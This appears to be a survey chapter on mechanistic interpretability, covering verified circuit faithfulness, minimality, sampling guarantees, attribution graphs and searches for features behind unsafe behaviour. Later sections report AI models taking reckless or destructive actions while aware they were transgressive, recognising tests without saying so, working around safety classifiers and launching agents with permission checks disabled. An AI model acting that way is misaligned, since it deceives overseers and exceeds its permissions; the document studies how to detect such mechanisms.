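Faithfulness scores usually come from a sample of prompts, and a circuit that matches the model on that sample may fail on a nearby input. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, used neural network verifiers to rule out such failures. A verifier is a program that calculates bounds on a network's output over a continuous region of inputs, such as all images whose pixel values differ from those of a given image by at most a small amount.

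Let *M*(*z*) be the model's output on input *z*, and *C*(*z*; *v*) the circuit's output when everything outside it has the patched values *v*. A circuit is input-robust over a region *Z* if

$$\|C(z; v) - M(z)\| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z \in Z$$

where δ is the largest difference the researcher will accept. The patched values stay fixed here, for example at zero. Patching-robustness instead fixes the input *x* and varies the patched values:

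$$\|C(x; v) - M(x)\| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } v \in H(Z)$$

where *H*(*Z*) contains all the values that the components outside the circuit can take when the model runs on inputs in *Z*. This removes the need to choose between zeros, averages and counterfactual values, because the circuit has to work with any values from that range.

Verifiers normally examine one network at a time, so Hadad and colleagues joined the model and a copy of the circuit into a single network. They then used the verifier to check whether the two outputs could ever differ by more than δ. For input-robustness, both halves receive the same input. For patching-robustness, the model receives a second input, and its activations on that input supply the circuit's patched values.

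The tests covered four image tasks and used small networks that are standard in verification research. The components were neurons in the handwritten-digit task and convolutional filters in the others. Both searches in the table remove components greedily and patch with zeros, but one checks faithfulness on sampled inputs and the other uses the verifier to check it over the whole region. The robust share is the percentage of circuits that stay within δ throughout the region.

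| Task | Sampling: components | Robust share | Time | Verification: components | Robust share | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 16.5 | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 19.2 | 100% | 50 min |
| Digits (MNIST) | 12.6 | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 15.8 | 100% | 10 min |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 28.9 | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 29.6 | 100% | 17 min |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 5.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 6.8 | 100% | 3 min |

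The verified circuits had only about one to three more components on average, so a circuit can be nearly the right size and still be fragile. The choice of patched values mattered too. When Hadad and colleagues built circuits by patching in zeros or averages, between 33% and 63% of them stayed faithful across the full range of patched values. Verified circuits of similar size all stayed faithful, but took between 3 and 90 minutes each to find.

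Unlike the estimated Taylor bounds on gradient scores, these guarantees hold for every point in the region. They cover the circuit's faithfulness but not the completeness of the search, so a circuit could pass verification even if it leaves out a redundant part of the mechanism.

Applying the method to language models raises two further problems. Current verifiers cannot handle state-of-the-art models, as Hadad and colleagues acknowledge. Text also consists of discrete tokens, so most points in a small region around a prompt's embeddings would not correspond to any real prompt. A reworded jailbreak would usually fall outside that region, so an auditor could not rely on the proof to know whether the circuit still worked on it.

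### Four grades of minimality

A verified circuit may also be larger than necessary. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four meanings of "minimal" and illustrate them with a toy model whose inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, are each 0 or 1. The model combines the outputs of six components with XOR, which outputs 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. Component A outputs *x*₂, B and C both output *x*₁, D and E both output *x*₁ XOR *x*₂, and F always outputs 0. B and C cancel, as do D and E, so the model outputs *x*₂.

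| Grade | Requirement | Example in the toy model |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular component breaks the circuit | A, B, C, D, E, F |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | A, B, C |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any set of components breaks it | B, D |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | A |

The circuit of A, B and C is only locally minimal because removing B and C together leaves A, which is enough. Greedy removal can also end at a circuit that is only locally minimal. If it tests the six components in order, it drops only F, because removing any one of A, B, C, D or E changes the output. It therefore returns five components, although one is enough. Repeated passes would not help, because removing any single one of the five still breaks the circuit.

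Greedy removal works better if faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. This circuit monotonicity concerns the components a researcher keeps, whereas the monotonicity assumption in group testing concerns the ones in a patched pool. Hadad and colleagues proved that, with circuit monotonicity, a single greedy pass always ends at a subset-minimal circuit:

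1. Suppose the greedy search returns a circuit *C*, but a smaller circuit *S* inside it is also faithful.
2. Choose a component *i* that is in *C* but not in *S*.
3. When the search tested *i*, the remaining components still included all of *C*, and therefore all of *S*.
4. Removing *i* at that point would have left a set containing *S*. By monotonicity, this set would have been faithful.
5. The search would then have removed *i*, so *i* could not be in *C*. This contradiction shows that no such *S* exists.

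The pass takes one faithfulness test per component. Without monotonicity, finding even a locally minimal circuit can take a number of tests proportional to *N*².

Ordinary faithfulness scores are not monotonic. On the name task in GPT-2 small, the 26-head circuit was less faithful than the 13-head circuit inside it. With δ = 0.2 logits, adding the other 13 heads would turn a faithful circuit into an unfaithful one.

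Hadad and colleagues proved that monotonicity does hold if the verifier certifies both kinds of robustness and two further conditions are met. The region that supplies the patched values must include the whole input region, and any mixture of activations from different inputs must be one that some single input could produce. The last condition is demanding. It fails, for example, if two heads always carry the same name, because no prompt would make one carry "Jessica" and the other "Ashley".

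Even a subset-minimal circuit may not be the smallest, as B and D show. To find the smallest, Hadad and colleagues look for blocking sets, sets of components whose joint removal breaks the behaviour. Suppose a behaviour needs component P and either Q or R. Removing P breaks it, and so does removing Q and R together. Every faithful circuit must contain at least one member of each blocking set, so the smallest circuits are P with Q and P with R.

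When circuit monotonicity holds, even an incomplete list of blocking sets gives a lower limit on the size of any faithful circuit. Hadad and colleagues listed blocking sets of up to three components in their experiments. Some circuits found by greedy search matched the resulting limit, which proves that no smaller circuit is faithful.

Blocking sets also help find missed components. For example, the set of Q and R identifies two backups that single ablations would not reveal. But the number of candidate sets grows as fast as it does when patching every pair and triple of components, and the verifier might have to test nearly all of them.

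### What a sample of prompts can establish

When a model is too large to verify, a researcher can test a circuit on random prompts to estimate how often it disagrees with the model. If the circuit gives a different answer from the model on at least 5% of prompts, the chance that it agrees on all of *n* random prompts is at most 0.95<sup>*n*</sup>. That chance falls below 5% when *n* reaches 59. So if a circuit agrees with the model on all 59 prompts, the researcher can be 95% confident that it disagrees on fewer than 5% of prompts from the same source.

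The prompts must be new, because a circuit chosen using certain prompts may match them for that reason alone. Trying several circuits also takes more prompts. With 100 candidates, each would need to agree on 149 prompts to keep the total risk of a wrong approval below 5%.

If a researcher assumes that a circuit is faithful and looks for evidence against it, a small sample will often contain none, even when the circuit is bad. Passing such a test with a small sample is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness. The calculation above avoids this problem by starting from the assumption that the circuit is unfaithful.

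The guarantee also covers only how often the circuit fails, and ruling out rarer failures takes many more prompts. It takes 299 prompts to rule out a failure rate of 1%, and about 3,000 to rule out 0.1%. If a dangerous behaviour appears on one prompt in a million, the researcher would need to sample about three million ordinary prompts or find a way to generate prompts that trigger it.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) cites Shi and colleagues (2024) as evidence that many published circuits do not pass both sufficiency and necessity tests. It also cites evidence that the name circuit can fail systematically on certain harmless types of input, which an average over all prompts would hide.

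Sampling error affects the search as well as the finished circuit. Makou and colleagues describe two results from Méloux and colleagues (2025). First, gradient-based attribution scores vary a lot between inputs, so a ranking from a small sample may be unstable. Second, in toy models small enough for the researchers to list every candidate explanation, several different circuits met the usual criteria at once. Using more prompts would make the scores more stable, but it could not identify one circuit if several are equally good.

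### Different circuits, same computation

If different prompts produce different circuits, the model may be using different mechanisms, or the search may be selecting different but equivalent sets of edges. Makou and colleagues tested this with a copying task. Given a sequence such as "A B C D" followed later by "A B C", the model must predict D. They drew the tokens from four frequency bands, ranging from rare to common in the model's training data, and added a control group that mixed tokens according to their frequency. They ran ACDC three times for each of the five groups on each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

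The circuits differed between bands, and those for rare tokens were consistently larger. But edges found in only one band generally helped with the others too, and activations were interchangeable between bands. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core of edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Makou and colleagues call the misleading difference phantom specialization, because someone comparing only the lists of edges might conclude that the models copy rare and common words differently. Runs within the same band also gave different circuits, which suggests that ACDC was picking from many equivalent sets of edges.

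To check that the tests could detect a real difference, small transformers were trained either to copy from the prompt or to give a memorised answer, depending on a cue. Ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and the tests detected the difference in those six. For the copying task, the smallest accuracy advantage the tests would usually detect was between 0.013 and 0.026, depending on the model. The tests could miss a smaller advantage, or a difference between token positions or between features inside a component. In a smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement, structurally different circuits also transferred between bands.

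The way researchers evaluate edges can hide these problems. Many studies test a circuit by keeping every outgoing edge from any component that has at least one edge in the circuit. If ACDC selects one of a head's 100 outgoing edges, the test keeps all 100. Makou and colleagues found that this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges.

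One suggestion is to run the search several times and keep the edges that appear in most runs. This gives a more stable circuit but can leave out more of the edges that matter. Suppose two edges can replace each other and each run keeps one of them at random. After three runs, exactly one of them will have appeared in most runs, so the majority rule discards the other. Keeping every edge that appears at least once would include both edges 75% of the time after three runs and 99.8% of the time after ten. If 11 edges were interchangeable, usually none would appear in most runs, and the majority rule would discard them all.

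## Finding safety-relevant mechanisms in the largest models

Nearly all the circuits described so far come from models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, and most perform well-defined tasks such as choosing a name. The most capable models are much larger, and the behaviours that worry safety researchers are rarer and harder to define. The few searches at this scale have mostly scored every candidate with a calculation that takes little compute, then intervened on a small number of them.

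### Multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla 70B

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz et al., 2023) studied how Chinchilla picks the letter of the right answer in a multiple-choice exam. The 70-billion-parameter model chose the right letter 68% of the time. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 26%, about the same as guessing, so the researchers could not have studied this ability in a smaller model.

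Chinchilla has 80 layers, each with 64 heads and an MLP, which makes 5,200 components at each token position. Lieberum and colleagues calculated each component's direct effect on the logits instead of patching them all. The residual stream is a sum, so once the final rescaling factor is fixed, every component adds a separate amount to each logit. One forward pass per prompt gives all these amounts. Over 128 prompts, 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLPs) accounted for 80% of the positive direct effect.

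The researchers then patched these 45 components, first one at a time and then together. The joint patch, using values from a question with a different correct letter, recovered most of the model's performance on that other question. Patching the 45 components separately on 128 prompts takes 5,760 queries, compared with about 666,000 for all 5,200 components.

The shortcut can miss components that act only through others. One head, L24H18, had a large total effect because it passes later heads information about which answer is correct. It also had enough direct effect to make the list, but a head with the same role and no direct effect would have been missed. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, which Lieberum and colleagues could not fully explain.

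They also found it easier to locate the heads than to work out what the heads compute. Some heads attend to the correct letter, and three dimensions of their queries and keys were enough to preserve performance on questions labelled A to D. This suggested that the heads pick out "the Nth item in a list". But when the labels were random letters, the same three dimensions recovered only a third to a half of the loss.

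### Searching learned features

A single head or neuron often has several unrelated roles, so later studies have mostly searched learned features. A sparse autoencoder turns an activation vector *h* into a much longer list of feature activations *z*, then reconstructs *h* from them:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here σ is a nonlinear function, and training sets the weights *W* and offsets *b* so that the reconstruction is close and few features are active at once. The full list of features is called a dictionary, and many of the features each respond to a single recognisable concept.

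A larger dictionary doesn't necessarily make a search longer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained a dictionary of 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model that Anthropic released in 2024. On average, 235 features were active on each token. If each feature is counted separately at each position, a 20-token prompt has 600 million candidates, but only about 4,700 are active. Patching a feature that is zero on both prompts of a pair changes nothing, so a search needs to test at most about 9,400 features, fewer than the 43,008 output coordinates of Qwen2-1.5B.

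This saving depends on the dictionary containing the mechanism. The Haiku dictionary had a reconstruction error of about 22%, and it has no features for whatever is in that missing part. So a guarantee that a search missed no feature would not cover the whole model.

*Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* describes and tries to extend sparse feature circuits, a method that Marks and colleagues introduced. The original method places three autoencoders in every layer, scores their features with integrated gradients and keeps those above a threshold. It worked on Gemma 2 2B, but an 80-layer model would need 240 autoencoders. The method also adds each autoencoder's reconstruction error back into the model as an error node. A poor autoencoder can therefore make a circuit smaller, because it leaves more information in the error node and the circuit needs fewer features to be equally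 faithful.

The Gemma 9B project used only four autoencoders, placed on the residual stream about ten layers apart, with a learned mask and no error nodes. Later layers get all their information from the residual stream, so these four points show which information the model needs, but not where the model computes it. One circuit of fewer than 20 features reached 95% faithfulness.

Another circuit led to a successful attack. When the model predicts the result of looking up a name in a Python dictionary, it relies on features that detect repeated words. The researchers therefore put the name among the dictionary's values instead of its keys, so Python would report an error. The model gave a probability of 66% to a digit and only 8% to the start of the error message.

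### Regression without interventions

Sparse regression can also connect features without patching any of them. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, run the model once on each prompt and save the feature activations. Their method, CircuitLasso, then predicts the features of a later layer, *Z*<sub>*j*</sub>, from those of an earlier one, *Z*<sub>*i*</sub>:

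$$\hat A = \arg\min_A \; \|Z_j - A^{\top} Z_i\|_F^2 + \lambda \|A\|_1$$

As in other sparse regressions, the second term sets most coefficients to zero, and each remaining coefficient in *A* becomes an edge.

On 17 tasks with known circuits, CircuitLasso's circuits differed from the correct ones by an average of 3.16 edges, compared with 2.98 for EAP-IG and 3.61 for EAP. Missed edges made up 81% of CircuitLasso's errors. It took a third as long as EAP-IG. In Gemma-2-9B, CircuitLasso took 107 seconds to select features for predicting people's professions, while an intervention-based method took 908. That test covered features at a single layer, so it does not show that CircuitLasso can trace a whole circuit in a model of this size.

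Regression finds features that vary together, but one may not cause the other. In GPT-2 small, CircuitLasso linked a feature for hunger and thirst to one for words ending in "-self". Yin and colleagues call this link spurious and suggest that the concepts often appear together in the training data. This kind of regression also tends to keep only one of two nearly identical predictors, so it could drop a backup feature. A researcher would still have to ablate the selected features to show that they are causal.

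The regression grows with the square of the dictionary size. If two layers each have a million features, there are a trillion possible edges between them.

### How attribution graphs work

Attribution graphs trace how active features affect each other on one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues build them as follows:

1. Train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and later ones.
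2. Substitute the transcoder for the MLPs. The result is called the replacement model.
3. Choose a prompt, and fix the attention weights and normalisation factors at the values they have in the original model. Add error terms for whatever the transcoder fails to reconstruct.
4. Calculate the direct effect of each active feature, input token and error term on every later active feature and on the output.
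5. Prune the graph to the parts that most influence the output.
6. Test the resulting explanation by changing features in the original model.

The error terms matter because the transcoder is imprecise. In a test on an 18-layer model, the replacement model from step 2 predicted the same next token as the original on only half of the prompts. After step 3, its outputs match the original's exactly, but only for the chosen prompt.

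Fixing the attention weights and normalisation factors makes the direct effects in step 4 exactly linear. Between the output of one feature and the input of another, a signal passes only through additions and multiplications by fixed numbers. The input to feature *t* is therefore a sum over its sources:

$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where *a*<sub>*s*</sub> is the activation of source *s*, and *w*<sub>*s*→*t*</sub> is the combined weight of all the direct paths from *s* to *t*. Suppose one feature has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.6, another has an activation of 1 and a weight of −0.4, and an error term adds 0.2. The input is 1.2 − 0.4 + 0.2 = 1.0. Removing the first feature's direct contribution lowers it by exactly 1.2, with none of the Taylor error of attribution patching.

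The result is exact only for direct effects in the substitute model. A feature activates only if its input passes a threshold, so effects that travel through several features are not linear. In the original model, changing a feature can also change the attention weights.

Each target feature needs its own backward pass. For a 20-token prompt with 4,700 active features, these passes take at most about as much compute as 9,400 forward passes, regardless of dictionary size. Training the transcoder takes a lot of additional compute, but researchers can reuse the trained transcoder for every prompt.

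### Pruning and checking the graphs

Even a short prompt can give a graph with millions of edges. To prune it, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and scale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If *A* is the matrix of these scaled edges, the total influence along paths of every length is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

Pruning keeps the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. Taking absolute values prevents positive and negative paths from cancelling; such cancellation is a common cause of misses in attribution patching. The default setting removes about 90% of the nodes and lowers the share of explained behaviour by about 20%. For one prompt about an acronym, the default graph had 55 nodes and a completeness score of 0.70, while a looser setting kept 236 nodes and scored 0.87.

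*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) used these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model named the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed a path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin" and a shortcut that skipped "Texas". Suppressing the Dallas features in the original model weakened the Texas features, as the graph predicted. Replacing the Texas features with California ones changed the answer to Sacramento.

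Broader checks gave mixed results. One feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first feature. One layer after a change, the substitute and original models also responded similarly, but the differences grew quickly over further layers.

Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are successes, and even these cover only a small part of what the model does. Ameisen and colleagues describe three kinds of failure:

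- **Attention.** Asked when the Second World War ended, Haiku chose the option labelled B. The graph traced the answer to the letter B in the prompt but did not explain why the model attended to it. The Chinchilla study examined exactly this step.
- **Missing features.** Haiku refused a request for malware written in scrambled letters. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal.
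- **Inactive features.** Haiku has "can't answer" features that other features suppress when it recognises a name. If the model wrongly answers a question, the cause may be a feature that stayed off, and the graph shows only features that are on.

The researchers found the suppressed features by comparing prompts about a famous person, Michael Jordan, with prompts about an invented one, Michael Batkin. Prompt pairs therefore remain useful even for a method designed for a single prompt.

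### A feature behind two kinds of misalignment

OpenAI has used gradient attribution to search a dictionary of features for the causes of unsafe behaviour. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, studied a model fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information that had also begun to behave badly on other subjects. Ablating each of about 2 million features separately would have taken too many forward passes.

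Instead of writing counterfactual prompts, the researchers sampled several answers to the same prompt and paired a misaligned answer with an acceptable one. They collected 35 such pairs. For each answer, they estimated how much replacing feature *i* at token *t* with its average value would reduce the probability of that answer:

$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t - \bar a)\cdot d_i\big)$$

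Here *g*<sub>*t*</sub> is the gradient of the answer's loss (its negative log probability), *d*<sub>*i*</sub> is the feature's direction, *a*<sub>*t*</sub> is the activation vector, and *ā* is its average over many prompts. They averaged the estimates over the prompt's tokens, subtracted the acceptable answer's score from the misaligned answer's score, and kept the 100 features with the largest differences.

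They checked these 100 features by steering, which means adding or subtracting a feature's direction while the model writes. They suppressed each feature in the misaligned model and activated it in a separate aligned model, and GPT-5 graded the new answers. Many of these features changed the amount of misalignment, more than in the set of 100 features whose activations differed most between the two models.

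A second search used 148 pairs and a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it should not have. The same feature ranked first in both searches. It responds to outraged, provocative political writing, and activating it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%.

These tests are good evidence that the feature can cause both behaviours, but they give little assurance that the search found every important feature, because gradients alone ruled out nearly all of the dictionary. Dupre la Tour and Mossing also steered with random features as a baseline. But even if 100 random features all had weak effects, the 95% confidence limit would still allow up to 3% of the dictionary, or about 59,000 features, to have strong ones.

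Examining only the features at one end of a ranking can also miss part of a mechanism. OpenAI found a "misaligned persona" feature in GPT-4o by looking at the features whose activations rose most after training on bad advice. *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a later OpenAI paper, looked at the features whose activations fell most and found several that support aligned behaviour.

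### Interpretability in Anthropic's safety tests

Anthropic first included mechanistic interpretability in a model's safety evaluation with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, Anthropic also used attribution graphs and autoencoder features to investigate the model's behaviour. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary, Anthropic trained an autoencoder on a layer about two thirds of the way through the later Claude Mythos Preview and used gradients to pick out causally important features, including ones labelled "avoiding suspicion" and "security bypass".

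In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal. Interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware, while taking these actions, that they were transgressive. Anthropic also found that the model sometimes recognised a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning, so monitoring that text alone would miss such cases.

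A feature can be active during a bad action without helping to cause it. For example, a feature for "avoiding suspicion" might represent the content of a document the model is reading. Researchers could test whether the feature contributes to the action by suppressing it and measuring whether the action becomes less likely.

### Why safety mechanisms are harder to find

Matched prompts are scarce for most unsafe behaviours. In the name task, swapping one name gives a clean comparison, but changing a single word doesn't make an honest agent deceptive. Prompts that differ in many ways activate many irrelevant components. Pairing two answers to the same prompt, as OpenAI did, avoids this problem, but only if the model sometimes behaves well and sometimes badly on that prompt.

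Circuits are harder to find in agents because agent runs are long. If an agent has processed 100,000 tokens and a dictionary has 235 active features per token, there are 23.5 million active features to consider, and every query has to process a very long text. The outcome of a run, such as whether the agent deleted a file without permission, also has no useful gradient, because the model samples each token as a discrete choice. A researcher can instead replay the run up to the decisive action and measure the log probability of that action. This measurement has a gradient, but it ignores any earlier decision that made the action possible.

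Some large models use a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to only a few of many MLPs. Suppose the router picks whichever of two experts scores higher, and the scores are 0.51 and 0.49. A patch that lowers the first score by 0.03 switches the token to the other expert and can change the output abruptly. An ordinary gradient treats the choice of expert as fixed, so it does not capture the switch. If an expert did not run on the counterfactual prompt, its neurons also have no counterfactual values to patch in.

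Safety mechanisms may also be redundant, as Sovrano and colleagues suggested for refusals, so a search that tests one component at a time can miss them.

Patching requires access to activations, and gradient methods require the model's weights or help from someone who has them. Most outside researchers can only send text to the leading closed models and read the reply. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) offers attribution graphs for open-weight models, and developers have tested the *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) library on models of up to 14 billion parameters. For the largest closed models, outsiders mostly depend on what the labs choose to search for and publish.

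### A budget for one run in 1,000

A search cannot start until the researcher has examples of the behaviour. If it appears in a share *p* of independent runs, collecting *m* examples takes *m*/*p* runs on average. To have a 95% chance of collecting enough, the researcher needs the smallest *n* for which

$$\sum_{i=0}^{m-1} \binom{n}{i} p^i (1-p)^{n-i} \le 0.05$$

The table gives the results for a behaviour that appears once in 1,000 runs.

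| Examples needed | Average runs | Runs for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1, to see the behaviour at all | 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 35, as in OpenAI's first search | 35,000 | 45,000 |
| 148, as in OpenAI's second search | 148,000 | 169,000 |
| 433, as in the guaranteed sweep of 144 heads | 433,000 | 468,000 |

Real behaviours can be rarer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model worked around safety classifiers or launched other agents with permission checks disabled in fewer than one in 10,000 monitored completions. At that rate, every number in the table would be at least ten times larger.

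Someone also has to identify the bad runs. Suppose about 45 of 45,000 runs are bad, and an automated grader catches all of them but wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would flag about 450 runs by mistake, so a person would have to check nearly 500 transcripts to find the 45 real examples.

Generating a run takes roughly as much compute as one forward pass over the finished text, because the model processes each token once. For 35 pairs, a search like OpenAI's would therefore need about:

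- 45,000 forward passes to generate the runs;
- 210 to score 2 million features on the 70 answers with gradients;
- 7,000 to ablate each of the top 100 features on the same answers.

Generating the runs takes 86% of the total, so a faster search method would save little. By comparison, ablating all 2 million features one at a time on each of the 70 answers would take 140 million forward passes.

This budget assumes the researcher measures how each ablation changes the probability of the recorded answers. Measuring how often the behaviour occurs in new runs would be far slower. If ablating a feature halved the rate from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000, detecting the change with 80% probability at the usual 5% significance level would take about 47,000 runs with the feature ablated and as many without. The unablated runs could be reused for every feature, but testing 100 features would still take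 4.7 million ablated runs.

The easiest way to need fewer runs is to find prompts that trigger the behaviour more often. If it appears in one run in 20 on those prompts, collecting 35 examples takes about 700 runs on average. Writing the bad answers by hand would avoid sampling, but Dupre la Tour and Mossing argue that attribution works best on answers the model itself has produced.

Prompts designed to provoke a behaviour may trigger a different mechanism from the one that causes its rare occurrences in ordinary use. A researcher could check this by ablating the features found on the provoked examples and seeing whether the behaviour becomes less likely in ordinary ones. Collecting even ten ordinary examples would take about 10,000 runs.
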